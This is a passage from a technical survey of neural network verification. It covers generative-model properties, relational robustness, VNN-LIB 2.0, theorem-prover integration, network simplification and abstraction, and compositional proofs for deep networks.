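Local robustness has a similar weakness at the network's own input. Most images within a small distance of a photograph are the photograph plus random-looking noise. It is also hard to describe "every view of the taxiway from two metres left of the centre line" using ranges of pixel values.

Composition offers a way to write such a condition. In DNNP, `No.compose(Ni)` joins two networks so that the output of Ni becomes the input of No. If Ni is a generative model G, which turns a few numbers z into an image, the property becomes

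for all z in Z: ψ(N(G(z))) holds.

The weights of N do not change, and G is part of the input condition. DNNV's documentation credits Toledo and colleagues with the idea of using generative models this way.

One example is a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Sydney Katz and colleagues joined it to a conditional generative adversarial network. In such a network, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. The network is "conditional" because the generator also receives a description of what to draw, in this case the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The generator takes two more numbers as input, each between −0.8 and 0.8, to account for changes in the surroundings.

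The joined network has four inputs, while the controller alone has one for every pixel. Having so few inputs makes it practical to split the input region, as with the aircraft networks. The competition's version has 60 problems, each of which is to determine whether the controller's output stays within a margin of a linear formula. According to Ladner and colleagues, nine tools settled every problem, with 59 properties true and one false.

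The team behind Marabou used the same construction for changes that occur in practice. Their generative model takes an image of a handwritten digit and a code for a shearing distortion, and passes the slanted digit to a classifier. The image is fixed and the code varies within a ball around a typical distortion. Six tools settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and refuting eight.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. If every training image showed a dry taxiway in daylight, the proof probably does not apply to rain, and it does not cover a truck on the taxiway. The generator can also produce an image that does not match its input. Another competition benchmark tests this by having a generator draw a vehicle at a given distance and a discriminator estimate the distance from the picture. In 12 of the 21 problems, verifiers found inputs for which the estimate fell outside the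 permitted range. Either network may be at fault, and the problems were chosen for a competition, so the figure is not a failure rate. It does show that we cannot assume, without checking, that a generated image matches the distance given to the generator.

Defenders can answer that the alternatives also leave gaps. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, rather than a learned generator, to calculate each pixel's range of values as a camera moves. The resulting box contains every view along the camera's path, but also every other combination of pixel values within those ranges. The benchmark's camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

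It is also possible to widen what the generator covers by adding a small error to each pixel:

for all z in Z and all e with ‖e‖∞ ≤ ε: ψ(N(G(z) + e)) holds.

This covers every image within ε of one that G can generate. One can test whether it includes a given photograph by searching for a z that brings G(z) within ε of it. Repeating the search on a set of real photographs estimates what fraction of such photographs the proof covers. However, the extra errors bring back one input per pixel, which makes the problem harder again.

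The objection matters less for a refuted property, because the counterexample includes an image that anyone can give to N alone to see the wrong output. A person still has to judge whether such an image could occur. For a proved property, the guarantee is exact for the images that G can draw, but how well those images represent the real world still has to be tested.

### Comparing two runs of one network

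Some properties involve two inputs. A network is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature, with the others unchanged, never lowers the output. For example, databases use networks to estimate how many records match a query, and making a query broader should not reduce the estimate.

Global robustness is another such property. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for a region Ω and one chosen output:

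for all x and x′ in Ω: if ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ.

In adaptive cruise control, for example, similar conditions should lead to similar actions. A classifier that uses two classes cannot be locally robust at every input, because it has to switch between them somewhere, and inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The global definition of robustness instead limits how much an output value can change.

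The usual method is to place two copies of the network, with the same weights, side by side. The input condition relates x, the input to the first copy, to x′, the input to the second, and the output condition compares their outputs. An ordinary verifier can handle the pair as one larger network, but it may lose the relationship between the copies.

Suppose we want to prove that y in the example network never falls when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. On the square, y ranges from 0 to 2, so separate bounds for the two copies show only that the difference lies between −2 and 2, which is too loose to prove the property. Let Δ be the value in the second copy minus the value in the first. Both Δz₁ and Δz₂ equal Δx₁, which is not negative. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so Δh₁ and Δh₂ are not negative either, and neither is Δy, which proves the property. The same property is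 false for x₂, since y falls from 1 to 0 between the inputs (0, −1) and (0, 0).

Global robustness takes more work. If each input may change by up to 0.1, then Δz₁ and Δz₂ lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Fukuda and colleagues start from an earlier method, RaVeN, which encloses the change in a ReLU's output between two lines. If Δz lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l).

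Here the upper line is Δz/2 + 0.1. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives Δy ≤ Δx₁ + 0.2 ≤ 0.3, which is too loose to prove the specification if it allows a change of only 0.25.

SABRE, the method Fukuda and colleagues propose, splits on the sign of a difference such as Δz₁. If Δz is at least 0, then Δh lies between 0 and Δz. If Δz is negative, Δh lies between Δz and 0.

| Case | Upper bound on Δy | Largest value |
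|---|---|---|
| No split | Δx₁ + 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Δz₁ ≥ 0 and Δz₂ ≥ 0 | Δz₁ + Δz₂ = 2Δx₁ | 0.2 |
| Δz₁ ≥ 0 and Δz₂ < 0 | Δz₁ = Δx₁ + Δx₂ | 0.2 |
| Δz₁ < 0 and Δz₂ ≥ 0 | Δz₂ = Δx₁ − Δx₂ | 0.2 |
| Δz₁ < 0 and Δz₂ < 0 | 0 | 0 |

Exchanging the two copies gives the matching lower bound, so y never changes by more than 0.2, and the property holds.

Splitting on differences also lowers the maximum number of cases. If two copies have k unstable neurons each, splitting on all 2k neurons gives up to 4ᵏ cases, while splitting on the k differences gives up to 2ᵏ. But a split on a difference does not make the ReLU linear. If Δz is 0.1, Δh can still be anything from 0 to 0.1, depending on where the two inputs lie. SABRE can therefore split on every difference without reaching an answer, and Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that it is incomplete.

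SABRE was tested on 817 problems involving aircraft networks and classifiers for digits, everyday objects and traffic signs. It solved more problems than branch and bound on individual neurons, and took less time. Its rule for choosing which difference to split also did better than a random choice.

### What VNN-LIB could not express, and what version 2.0 adds

VNN-LIB is a shared language, while DNNP belongs to one toolkit, so VNN-LIB's limits affect more people. Version 1.0 allowed only one network, with one input array and one output array. Users who needed two copies of a network had to merge them into one file, and Roy and colleagues object that this hides that the copies are identical. A verifier then cannot reuse its bounds from one copy for the other. Another limit affected the taxiing benchmark, whose property compares the output with a formula in the inputs. Its developers had to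 add a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. Version 1.0 also had no formal grammar, and verifiers came to accept incompatible variants of the language.

*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) presented a first draft in July 2025. Two master's students did most of the work on the draft, with help from the original VNN-LIB team in Italy. The finished standard followed in December. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists support for multiple networks, multiple inputs and outputs, hidden layers and explicit number types.

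A version 2.0 specification first declares its networks and then states conditions on their variables. The main part of the monotonicity question for the example looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
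(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x₁ in the first copy and U[0] is x₁ in the second. The last line describes the failure, as usual, and further lines would keep all inputs between −1 and 1. The `equal-to` line means that both declarations use the same model file. Two different files that compute the same function do not qualify. A related declaration, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect verifiers to run much faster when they use this information, but report no measurements.

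The same specification can be used with many models, because the user states which ONNX file belongs to which declaration when starting the verifier, and the standard matches inputs and outputs by their order. But a specification has to refer to hidden values by their names in the file, and exporting the model again may change those names, much as it may move a cut in DNNP.

Another difference from slicing is that a declared hidden value must come from an actual input, because the standard defines it as the result of running the network on that input. If a specification for the example network requires h₁ = h₂ = 2, the answer is "unsat", whereas the slice N[3:] accepts those values. Declaring the value therefore avoids the false counterexample, but the verifier has to analyze the earlier layers too.

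Each declaration also gives a number type. With a type such as `float32`, the property is about the rounded arithmetic that computers use. With `real`, the user explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Specifications can use only three arithmetic operations, addition, subtraction and multiplication, so conditions with sines and cosines, such as those for power flow in an electricity grid, still have to be part of a network.

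Adoption of version 2.0 has been quick. In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions of the language, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could handle most of the new files. Four benchmarks in the extended track existed only in version 2.0, including one with 50 monotonicity problems on aircraft networks and another with 50 problems on isomorphic networks. Only six of the 13 tools appear in that track's ranking, so fewer tools support the new kinds of question than the new syntax. The organisers plan to move fully to version 2.0 in 2027.

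### A network property as a step in a larger proof

As with the aircraft networks, a proof about a network does not by itself show that the whole system is safe. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by connecting the verifier Marabou to Agda, an interactive theorem prover (a program that checks proofs written by people).

Their example is a car on a straight road that extends 3 units either side of its centre line. In each time step, the crosswind changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its velocity plus the wind. A sensor reports the position with an error of at most 0.25. A neural network c takes the new reading s′ and the previous reading s, and returns a change in velocity. The proof needs only one fact about it:

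if |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25, then |c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p and p′ be the last two positions. With no steering and a steady wind, the car would move by the same amount again and reach 2p′ − p. The network adds c, and the wind adds a change d, so the next position is 2p′ − p + c + d. Each position is the sensor reading minus its error, so p = s − e and p′ = s′ − e′. Substituting these gives

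next position = (c + 2s′ − s) − 2e′ + e + d.

The bracket is smaller than 1.25 in size, and the other terms are at most 0.5, 0.25 and 1. The total is less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Since a position within 3 always produces a reading within 3.25, the same argument applies to the next step and every later one. The car starts at the centre, so it never leaves the road.

Marabou checks the condition on c, and Agda checks the rest. The network stays in its ONNX file, and Agda treats it as a function with one known property. Vehicle stores a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, so that a proof about one version is not applied to another unnoticed. Earlier proofs of this kind copied networks of 10 or 20 nodes into the prover Coq. This network has more than 20,000 nodes, though Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that a far smaller one would be enough for the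 task.

Agda accepts Marabou's answer without checking the proof about the network, so a fault like the one in the 2023 competition would invalidate the theorem about the car. The model also has to satisfy the condition, which Daggitt and colleagues consider very unlikely after ordinary training. Vehicle can therefore turn the same specification into a training objective, but training on it modifies the model.

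Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the general scheme as two statements:

ψ(N), and for every function f: if ψ(f), then Φ(W(S(f))).

Here ψ is the property of the network, S is the ordinary software around it, W is a model of the physical world and Φ is the safety of the whole system. The statement about f covers every possible controller, so if developers retrain the network, they only need to verify ψ again. The longer proof about the car remains valid.

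Other tools analyse the network and the physics together, which is more automatic but usually gives guarantees only for a limited period. The 2026 version of Vehicle works with four theorem provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra), and Daggitt and colleagues repeated the proof about the car in all four.

The car example is simplified because the car moves in discrete steps. A more realistic example is a medical device with a neural controller, where differential equations describe how the state changes continuously. A proof in Rocq shows that the device stays safe indefinitely. An earlier project obtained such guarantees with two separate tools, but its researchers had to combine the two parts of the proof on paper. The techniques also apply to other systems whose safety property guarantees exponential decay, meaning that a deviation shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per unit of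 time.

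## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

If a verifier does not support an operation or property, software can often rewrite it in a form the verifier supports. Similar methods can make a network smaller and so quicker to verify.

The strictest kind of rewriting is simplification, which turns the graph of a network N into another graph N′ such that

N′(x) = N(x) for every x.

Any verdict on N′ therefore also holds for N, although rounding can make the two differ slightly on a real computer.

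### Folding layers together

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a toolkit that simplifies networks, for example by removing batch normalisation whenever it directly follows an affine layer or a convolution. The paper names Neurify and Marabou as verifiers that had no explicit support for batch normalisation.

Suppose the earlier layer computes Wx + b. With mean μ, spread σ, and constants γ and β for scaling and shifting, batch normalisation turns this into

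γ(Wx + b − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)Wx + (γ/σ)(b − μ) + β.

The right-hand side is a single affine layer with

W′ = (γ/σ)W and b′ = (γ/σ)(b − μ) + β.

If W = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, σ = 2, γ = 4 and β = 0.5, then γ/σ = 2, so W′ = 4 and b′ = 2 × (1 − 3) + 0.5 = −3.5. For the input x = 1, the original first layer gives 3, which batch normalisation turns into 0.5. The new layer gives 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 in one step. In a convolution, each output channel has its own values of μ, σ, γ and β, so the toolkit rescales each channel's weights separately.

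Folding is valid only after training, because during training μ and σ usually depend on the current batch of examples. It also fails if there is a ReLU between the two layers, since a ReLU is not affine. When there is no suitable layer to fold into, DNNV converts the batch normalisation into a separate convolution.

The extended version of the paper by Shriver and colleagues lists six other simplifications:

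- removing operations that have no effect, such as flattening an array that is already flat;
- replacing a matrix multiplication and the addition after it with one combined operation;
- merging two consecutive affine layers, since W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂);
- merging two consecutive convolutions in one special case;
- making a separate padding step part of the convolution or max-pooling that follows it;
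- moving an activation function, such as a ReLU, to before any operations that only reshape the array.

Such rules need strict conditions. For example, DNNV merges two convolutions only if the first rescales and shifts each channel separately, pixel by pixel, and neither pads the image with zeros. Suppose the first convolution adds 0.5 to every pixel and the second then pads the image with zeros. A merged layer would add the zeros before the shift, so they would count as 0.5 and the results near the edges would be wrong.

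### Turning one type of property into another

Verifiers also differ in the properties they accept. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only local robustness properties, which require the network to always predict the same class. Property reduction translates other properties into this type.

Shriver and colleagues illustrate it with a network that classifies images of clothing. The property is that if the network predicts "coat", then "pullover" must score at least as high as "sneaker". MIPVerify cannot take this property as it stands, so DNNV translates it in six steps:

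1. It negates the property. A counterexample is an allowed image for which "coat" has the highest score and "pullover" scores lower than "sneaker".
2. It writes this as linear inequalities. With ten classes and ties set aside, "coat has the highest score" becomes nine inequalities, such as sneaker − coat ≤ 0. The tenth is pullover − sneaker < 0.
3. It replaces "less than 0" with "at most −δ", where −δ is the largest number below 0 that the computer can represent.
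4. It appends a layer with one ReLU for each inequality. An inequality whose left-hand side is v and whose limit is c becomes ReLU(v − c), which is 0 if the inequality holds and positive if it fails.
5. It appends a final layer with two outputs. The first is the sum of the ten ReLUs, and the second is always 0.
6. It asks the verifier to prove that the first output is always larger than the second.

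The sum is 0 only if all ten inequalities hold, which means that the image is a counterexample. If the seven other classes all score 0 and we ignore the tiny δ, three cases look like this:

| Coat | Pullover | Sneaker | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | the property holds for this image |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | counterexample |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | the prediction is not "coat", so the property does not apply |

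The new problem is a robustness problem with two classes, where the first class has to win for every allowed image.

Some properties can fail in more than one way. For example, an output that must stay between 0 and 1 could fall below 0 or rise above 1. DNNV builds a separate network for each case, and the verifier must prove the new property for both networks to prove the original one.

Shriver and colleagues prove that the new problems are equivalent to the original one, but the third step depends on a largest representable number below 0, which exists for floating-point numbers but not for real numbers. A verifier that works with exact real numbers could therefore miss a violation in which "pullover" falls short of "sneaker" by less than δ. This gap is far too small to matter in most applications, but it is an exception to the equivalence.

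If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV automatically runs the network on it to confirm the violation.

In property reduction, the user supplies an unmodified model, but the verifier analyses a network built for one property. Adding output layers by hand to express the property produces a similar network. DNNV, however, derives the extra layers from the specification by a method with a general proof, and the trained part still computes the same function. The property-specific networks are also temporary.

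Shriver's newer tool, Agate, turns an ONNX model and a specification into a single model that encodes whether a counterexample exists, according to its description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. This model combines all the subproblems, for which DNNV may produce several networks. Agate could do this by taking the smallest of the sums from the fifth step, which is 0 exactly when at least one subproblem has a counterexample. It then searches for a counterexample with an adversarial attack, while also trying to prove the property by interval propagation and splitting the input region.

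Agate came last of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Shriver describes it as an early implementation and attributes part of the result to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The bug was in the code that processes counterexamples after the search, so the ranking is weak evidence of whether merging the model and the specification is a good idea.

### How much translation helps

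Shriver and colleagues tested how many more problems verifiers could run with DNNV. They paired 19 benchmarks with 13 verifiers and excluded pairs in which the verifier could not handle an activation function in the network. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) with it. The verifier Planet could run 5 benchmarks without DNNV and 16 with it, while nnenum went from 1 to 13.

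In this study, a verifier counted as supporting a benchmark if it could run on it, even if it solved none of the problems, so the figures measure only compatibility. DNNV could not make every verifier run on every benchmark. For example, Reluplex does not support convolutions, and some verifiers could not handle residual networks, in which connections skip over layers.

The study dates from 2021, when many verifiers had their own file formats. The annual competition now requires ONNX and VNN-LIB, which removes much of that incompatibility. But verifiers still support different operations. Bright, for example, which came seventh in 2026, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs.

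### Removing redundant neurons

A tool can also make a network smaller without changing what it computes. It can delete a ReLU that is always off, and it can merge the weighted sum of a ReLU that is always on into the next layer.

In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is always on and the network simplifies to

y = x₁ + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

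Outside this region, the two versions can differ.

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, use a verifier to find neurons that can be removed. They distinguish four kinds of redundancy:

- *Phase redundancy:* the neuron is always on or always off.
- *Forward redundancy:* the neuron switches, but later layers cancel out the effect of replacing it with a linear function.
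- *Relaxed redundancy:* a linear function can replace the neuron with an error below a chosen limit.
- *Result-preserving redundancy:* removing the neuron may change the scores, but never the predicted class.

Removing neurons of the first two kinds leaves every output unchanged. After removing neurons with result-preserving redundancy, proofs about the predicted class carry over to the original network, but proofs about the size of a score do not. Ordinary pruning guarantees neither the same outputs nor the same predicted class, because it removes neurons that merely seem unimportant.

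For relaxed redundancy, the best replacement for a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, is

uz/(u − l) − lu/(2(u − l)),

and its largest error is −lu/(2(u − l)). If z lies between −2 and 2, the replacement is z/2 + 0.5 and the error can reach 0.5. If z lies between −0.01 and 2, the error is at most about 0.005. Neurons that are almost always on or almost always off are therefore cheap to remove, although later layers can magnify the errors.

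Lahav and Katz run the quickest tests first. A mixed-integer solver computes bounds for each neuron, with about ten seconds per query, which identifies many neurons that never switch. Random inputs then rule out many other candidates by showing that they do switch. The verifier Marabou checks the remaining candidates, with a time limit of four hours per query. To test whether removing a neuron preserves the predicted class, Marabou compares two copies of the network, one with the neuron and one without.

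On the 45 aircraft networks, the method found that only 4.2% of neurons were always on or always off over the whole input domain. Allowing an error of up to 0.001 per neuron raised the share to 4.6%, but the guaranteed limit on the output error was then 2.64. With 0.01 per neuron, the share was 4.9% and the limit was 525.1. Lahav and Katz say that these limits are far from tight, but allowing these errors removes few additional neurons in any case.

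The method did much better after they divided the input domain into 32,768 equal parts and simplified a copy of the network for each. They call this "slicing", a term also used for cutting out part of a network's graph. In a random sample of 50 parts, they removed an average of 82.5% of neurons, made up of 70.2% that never switched and 12.3% that did not affect the predicted class. In some parts they could remove every neuron, leaving a linear function, while in another they could remove only 58%.

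To use the result, a program finds the part that contains the current input, then runs the network for that part. This makes each run faster but requires storing thousands of networks. Like other ways of dividing the input region, this method works best for networks with few input variables, since halving each variable's range three times multiplies the number of parts by eight for every variable.

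Permanently removing neurons that never switch may gain little for a single proof, since most verifiers already detect them and treat them as linear. Removal is more useful when many proofs share the same input region or when the smaller network will be deployed. Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023) remove such neurons before verification and rewrite the result as a plain sequence of affine and ReLU layers, partly so that it works with more verifiers.

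### Merging neurons and refining the result

When few neurons are redundant, a verifier can still work on a smaller network if it gives up exact equality. Suppose the property is that an output never exceeds c. It is enough to prove this for an abstract network N̄ whose output is never lower than the original's:

N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build N̄ by merging neurons. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, between 0 and 1:

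y = ReLU(3a − b) + ReLU(2a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The property is y ≤ 7. Raising the value of any of the three neurons raises y, so it is safe to replace them with one neuron that is never smaller than any of them. Its incoming weights are the largest of the originals, 3 for a and 1 for b, and its outgoing weight is the sum of the originals, which is 3. The abstract network is

ȳ = 3 ReLU(3a + b).

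Its maximum is 12, at a = b = 1, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The original network's output on this input is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which satisfies the property, so the counterexample is spurious and the abstract network is too coarse.

The next step is refinement, which separates a neuron from the merged group. The method of Elboher and colleagues picks the neuron for which the change in an incoming weight, multiplied by the change in the neuron's value at the spurious counterexample, is largest. Here it picks the third neuron, with a score of 16 against 4 and 6 for the others. The new abstract network is

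ȳ = 2 ReLU(3a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

Its maximum is 6, so the property holds for the abstract network and therefore for the original. The verifier has proved the property with two neurons instead of three. If this network had also been too coarse, another refinement would have restored the original, so the procedure is complete when the verifier is complete.

Taking the larger weights is safe here because the inputs, like ReLU outputs, are never negative. In a deeper network, raising one neuron's value may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value can only move the output in one direction. Merging then uses the largest incoming weights for copies that raise the output and the smallest for copies that lower it.

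The copying step does not change the function, but it can turn the 300 hidden neurons of an aircraft network into 1,200. Merging then reduces each hidden layer to four neurons or fewer. In tests by Elboher and colleagues, merging as far as possible was almost always faster than stopping once the abstract network violated the property at one of a set of sample inputs, even though it sometimes needed more refinements. They had expected stopping earlier to work better.

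They report that abstraction made Marabou significantly faster in most cases on the aircraft networks. But the abstract networks that finally settled the verification problems averaged 268.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the originals. That is only 13% fewer, so many of them must have needed a lot of refinement. A later method, presented in *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), aims to keep the abstract networks smaller. It can delete a neuron as well as merge two, and at each refinement it chooses the change that restores the most accuracy for the spurious counterexample.

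In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) merge neurons whose values hardly change anywhere in the input region, replacing them with constants plus an interval that covers the error. Suppose one neuron always lies between 0.98 and 1 and has an outgoing weight of 2, while another lies between 0.97 and 1 and has a weight of −1. Together they contribute between 0.96 and 1.03 to the next layer. The method removes both neurons and adds this interval to the next layer's constant.

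The method works with any activation function that acts on each value separately, including the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. The program removes neurons while it computes the bounds, so it never has to run the more demanding calculations on the full network. It starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons if the proof fails, going back to the original if necessary.

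A tolerance δ determines how far a neuron's value may vary around the constant. Ladner and Althoff tested several tolerances on digit classifiers with six layers of 200 neurons, using 100 correctly classified images. Each pixel could change by 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid network: neurons left | Sigmoid network: images verified | ReLU network: neurons left | ReLU network: images verified |
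|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 51% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

A larger tolerance makes the sigmoid network much smaller, with some loss of precision, but hardly changes the size of the ReLU network. Most of the ReLUs that the method removes are probably off throughout the region, so deleting them introduces no error.

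On another set of ReLU digit classifiers, with up to six layers of 256 neurons, the method verified all the images while keeping only 5 to 15% of the neurons. Ladner and Althoff report that verification time falls to a similar degree. They used CORA, their own group's verifier, and allowed pixel changes of at most 0.01, which barely affect many neurons. The reductions would probably be smaller for larger pixel changes.

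The two methods also differ in how far their abstract networks can be reused. Elboher and colleagues' network covers the original for every input, so it can also be used to prove an upper limit on the same output over other regions. Ladner and Althoff's network is valid only for the chosen region and any region inside it, which is still enough for branch and bound.

Checking an "unsat" result independently also requires a proof that the abstract network covers the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses CORA's merging method and produces a proof about the original network.

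### When an equivalent network is harder to verify

The ReluSplitter tool does the opposite of simplification. Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), take a neuron that never switches and replace it with neurons that do, without changing the network's outputs. Their method relies on the fact that

t = ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t).

In their example, a neuron computes ReLU(z) with z = x₁ + x₂ + 1, and z always lies between 3 and 7. The neuron is therefore always on. ReluSplitter picks a number inside this range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with

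ReLU(ReLU(z − 4.5) − ReLU(4.5 − z) + 4.5).

The inner part always equals z, so the result is unchanged. But z − 4.5 lies between −1.5 and 2.5, so both inner neurons are unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, which raises the maximum number of on-and-off combinations from 4 to 16. Some of these cannot occur because the two new neurons are never on at the same time.

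Before the change, a verifier can represent the neuron's output exactly as z. Afterwards, CROWN encloses each inner ReLU between two lines. If the resulting linear bounds on the output keep the same slope in z, the tightest they can be is z − 0.94 and z + 0.94. Recognising the pattern and replacing it with z would remove the problem, but none of DNNV's seven simplifications does this.

Li and Nguyen tested the effect on problems that verifiers could originally solve within one or two minutes. Since the new networks are also larger, they built control networks of the same size without adding unstable neurons. For 41 problems with fully connected digit classifiers, the average times relative to the original networks were as follows:

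| Verifier | Control network | Network with added unstable neurons | Timeouts with added unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1.1 times | 12.6 times | 3 |
| Marabou | 0.8 times | 6.6 times | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 1.1 times | 6.4 times | 0 |
| nnenum | 1.6 times | 7.5 times | 1 |

Size alone explains little of the slowdown, but the averages depend heavily on a few problems. The median time for α,β-CROWN rose by only 10%, while one problem took about 150 times as long. Its average time did not increase on the aircraft networks.

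On two sets of convolutional networks, α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 of the altered problems. Li and Nguyen ran these again with a 20-minute limit, and only seven were solved, although every original had taken less than two minutes. The same function may therefore be much easier to verify in another form, so a timeout does not show that a property is inherently hard to prove.

The altered networks can also reveal faults in verifiers, since the correct answer must be the same before and after the change. Li and Nguyen found no contradictory answers, but nnenum crashed on some altered networks although it handled the originals and the controls. The competition has included ReluSplitter problems since at least 2025, and the 2026 set has 120 problems on 104 networks.

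## Proving a large network part by part

A verifier can also run out of memory long before it reaches any time limit, mainly on deep networks. One remedy is to split the network into consecutive parts and prove something about each part separately.

### Why deep networks fill a GPU

The fastest verifiers run on graphics processors (GPUs), which usually have less memory than the computers that house them. The network's weights often take up only a small share of GPU memory. The coefficients that CROWN computes as it works back from a layer towards the input take up much more.

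These coefficients form a table with a row for every neuron that CROWN is bounding and a column for every neuron in the earlier layer. A convolutional layer with 32 channels of 32 × 32 values has 32,768 neurons. A full table between two such layers has over a billion entries and takes up about 4.3 gigabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

Verifiers avoid storing full tables where they can, but this gets harder with depth. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, use a small network to show why. It has a convolution, a layer of ReLUs and another convolution with three outputs, and each convolution combines three neighbouring values at a time. The table for the three outputs changes as CROWN moves back:

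1. In terms of the ReLUs' outputs, every row contains the same three weights, so the program stores three numbers.
2. Passing back through the ReLUs multiplies each weight by a neuron's slope. The slopes differ, so each row now needs its own three numbers, nine in total.
3. Passing back through the other convolution widens each row to five inputs, which makes 15 numbers.

On a 32 × 32 image, losing shared weights alone multiplies the storage by 1,024, and each further convolution widens the rows again.

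A deeper network also needs more backward passes, one for each layer with unstable neurons. The program by LeCates and Wu includes a variant, CROWN-IBP, that needs less computation because it skips the passes from hidden layers and uses interval bounds there instead. The resulting bounds are less precise.

The adjustable slopes of α-CROWN also take up memory, because the verifier keeps a separate set for each output it is bounding and each case in the batch. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that the slopes for a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights took up about 1.5 gigabytes during branch and bound with batches of 4,096 cases.

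Duong et al. tested how deep a network verifiers could process on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. They built residual networks of increasing depth from blocks, each a few layers with a connection that skips over them, and wrote ten robustness properties for each network. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could process networks of up to nine blocks, but with 12 blocks both ran out of memory on all ten properties. When the work was moved to the CPU, either the operating system stopped the program or a single pass of bound propagation took more than 30 minutes.

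### The proof rule

Duong and colleagues address this problem with CoVeNN, a tool that leaves the trained network unchanged and uses an existing verifier for the proofs. Two of its four developers, David Shriver and Matthew Dwyer, also designed DNNV.

Suppose that a cut divides N into N₁ and N₂, so that N(x) = N₂(N₁(x)). Let φ be the input condition, ψ the output condition and I a condition on the values v that cross the cut. The verifier has to prove two statements:

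for all x: if φ(x) holds, then I(N₁(x)) holds;

for all v: if I(v) holds, then ψ(N₂(v)) holds.

Any allowed input x then gives values at the cut that satisfy I, and those values give an output that satisfies ψ, so the property holds for N. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the condition I is a guarantee about N₁ and an assumption about N₂. Computer scientists have used it on other systems since the 1980s. A network with more cuts needs one condition at each cut.

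In CoVeNN, I is always a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each value. Boxes save memory because the tool can discard the tables of coefficients for N₁ and pass on only the limits, which come to 65,536 numbers for a cut with 32,768 values. Boxes also work with any activation function.

A user who cuts out a slice of a network to state a property also supplies the condition at the cut, whereas CoVeNN selects both the cuts and the conditions automatically.

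A cut has to cross every path from input to output. Inside a residual block, it would cross both the block's own layers and the connection that skips them, but between two blocks it crosses only one set of values. CoVeNN favours cuts that few values cross. It also favours cuts at the input of a layer, because existing verifiers handle the resulting parts well, and cuts as late in the network as possible, because they make the box more precise. It makes each part as large as the verifier can handle, to keep the number of parts low.

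### Finding a box that works

The box must be large enough to contain every output of N₁ and small enough for the proof about N₂ to succeed. Duong and colleagues illustrate the search for such a box with a network whose inputs satisfy −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The property to prove is y₁ > y₂, and N₁ passes two values, n₁ and n₂, to N₂.

1. *Coarse bounds.* The verifier proves that n₁ lies within ±5 and n₂ within ±10. This box is too large to prove the property of N₂.
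2. *Sampling.* A gradient search over actual inputs finds values of n₁ up to ±2 and of n₂ up to ±4. The true limits are at least this wide, and probably wider, since a search can miss the extremes.
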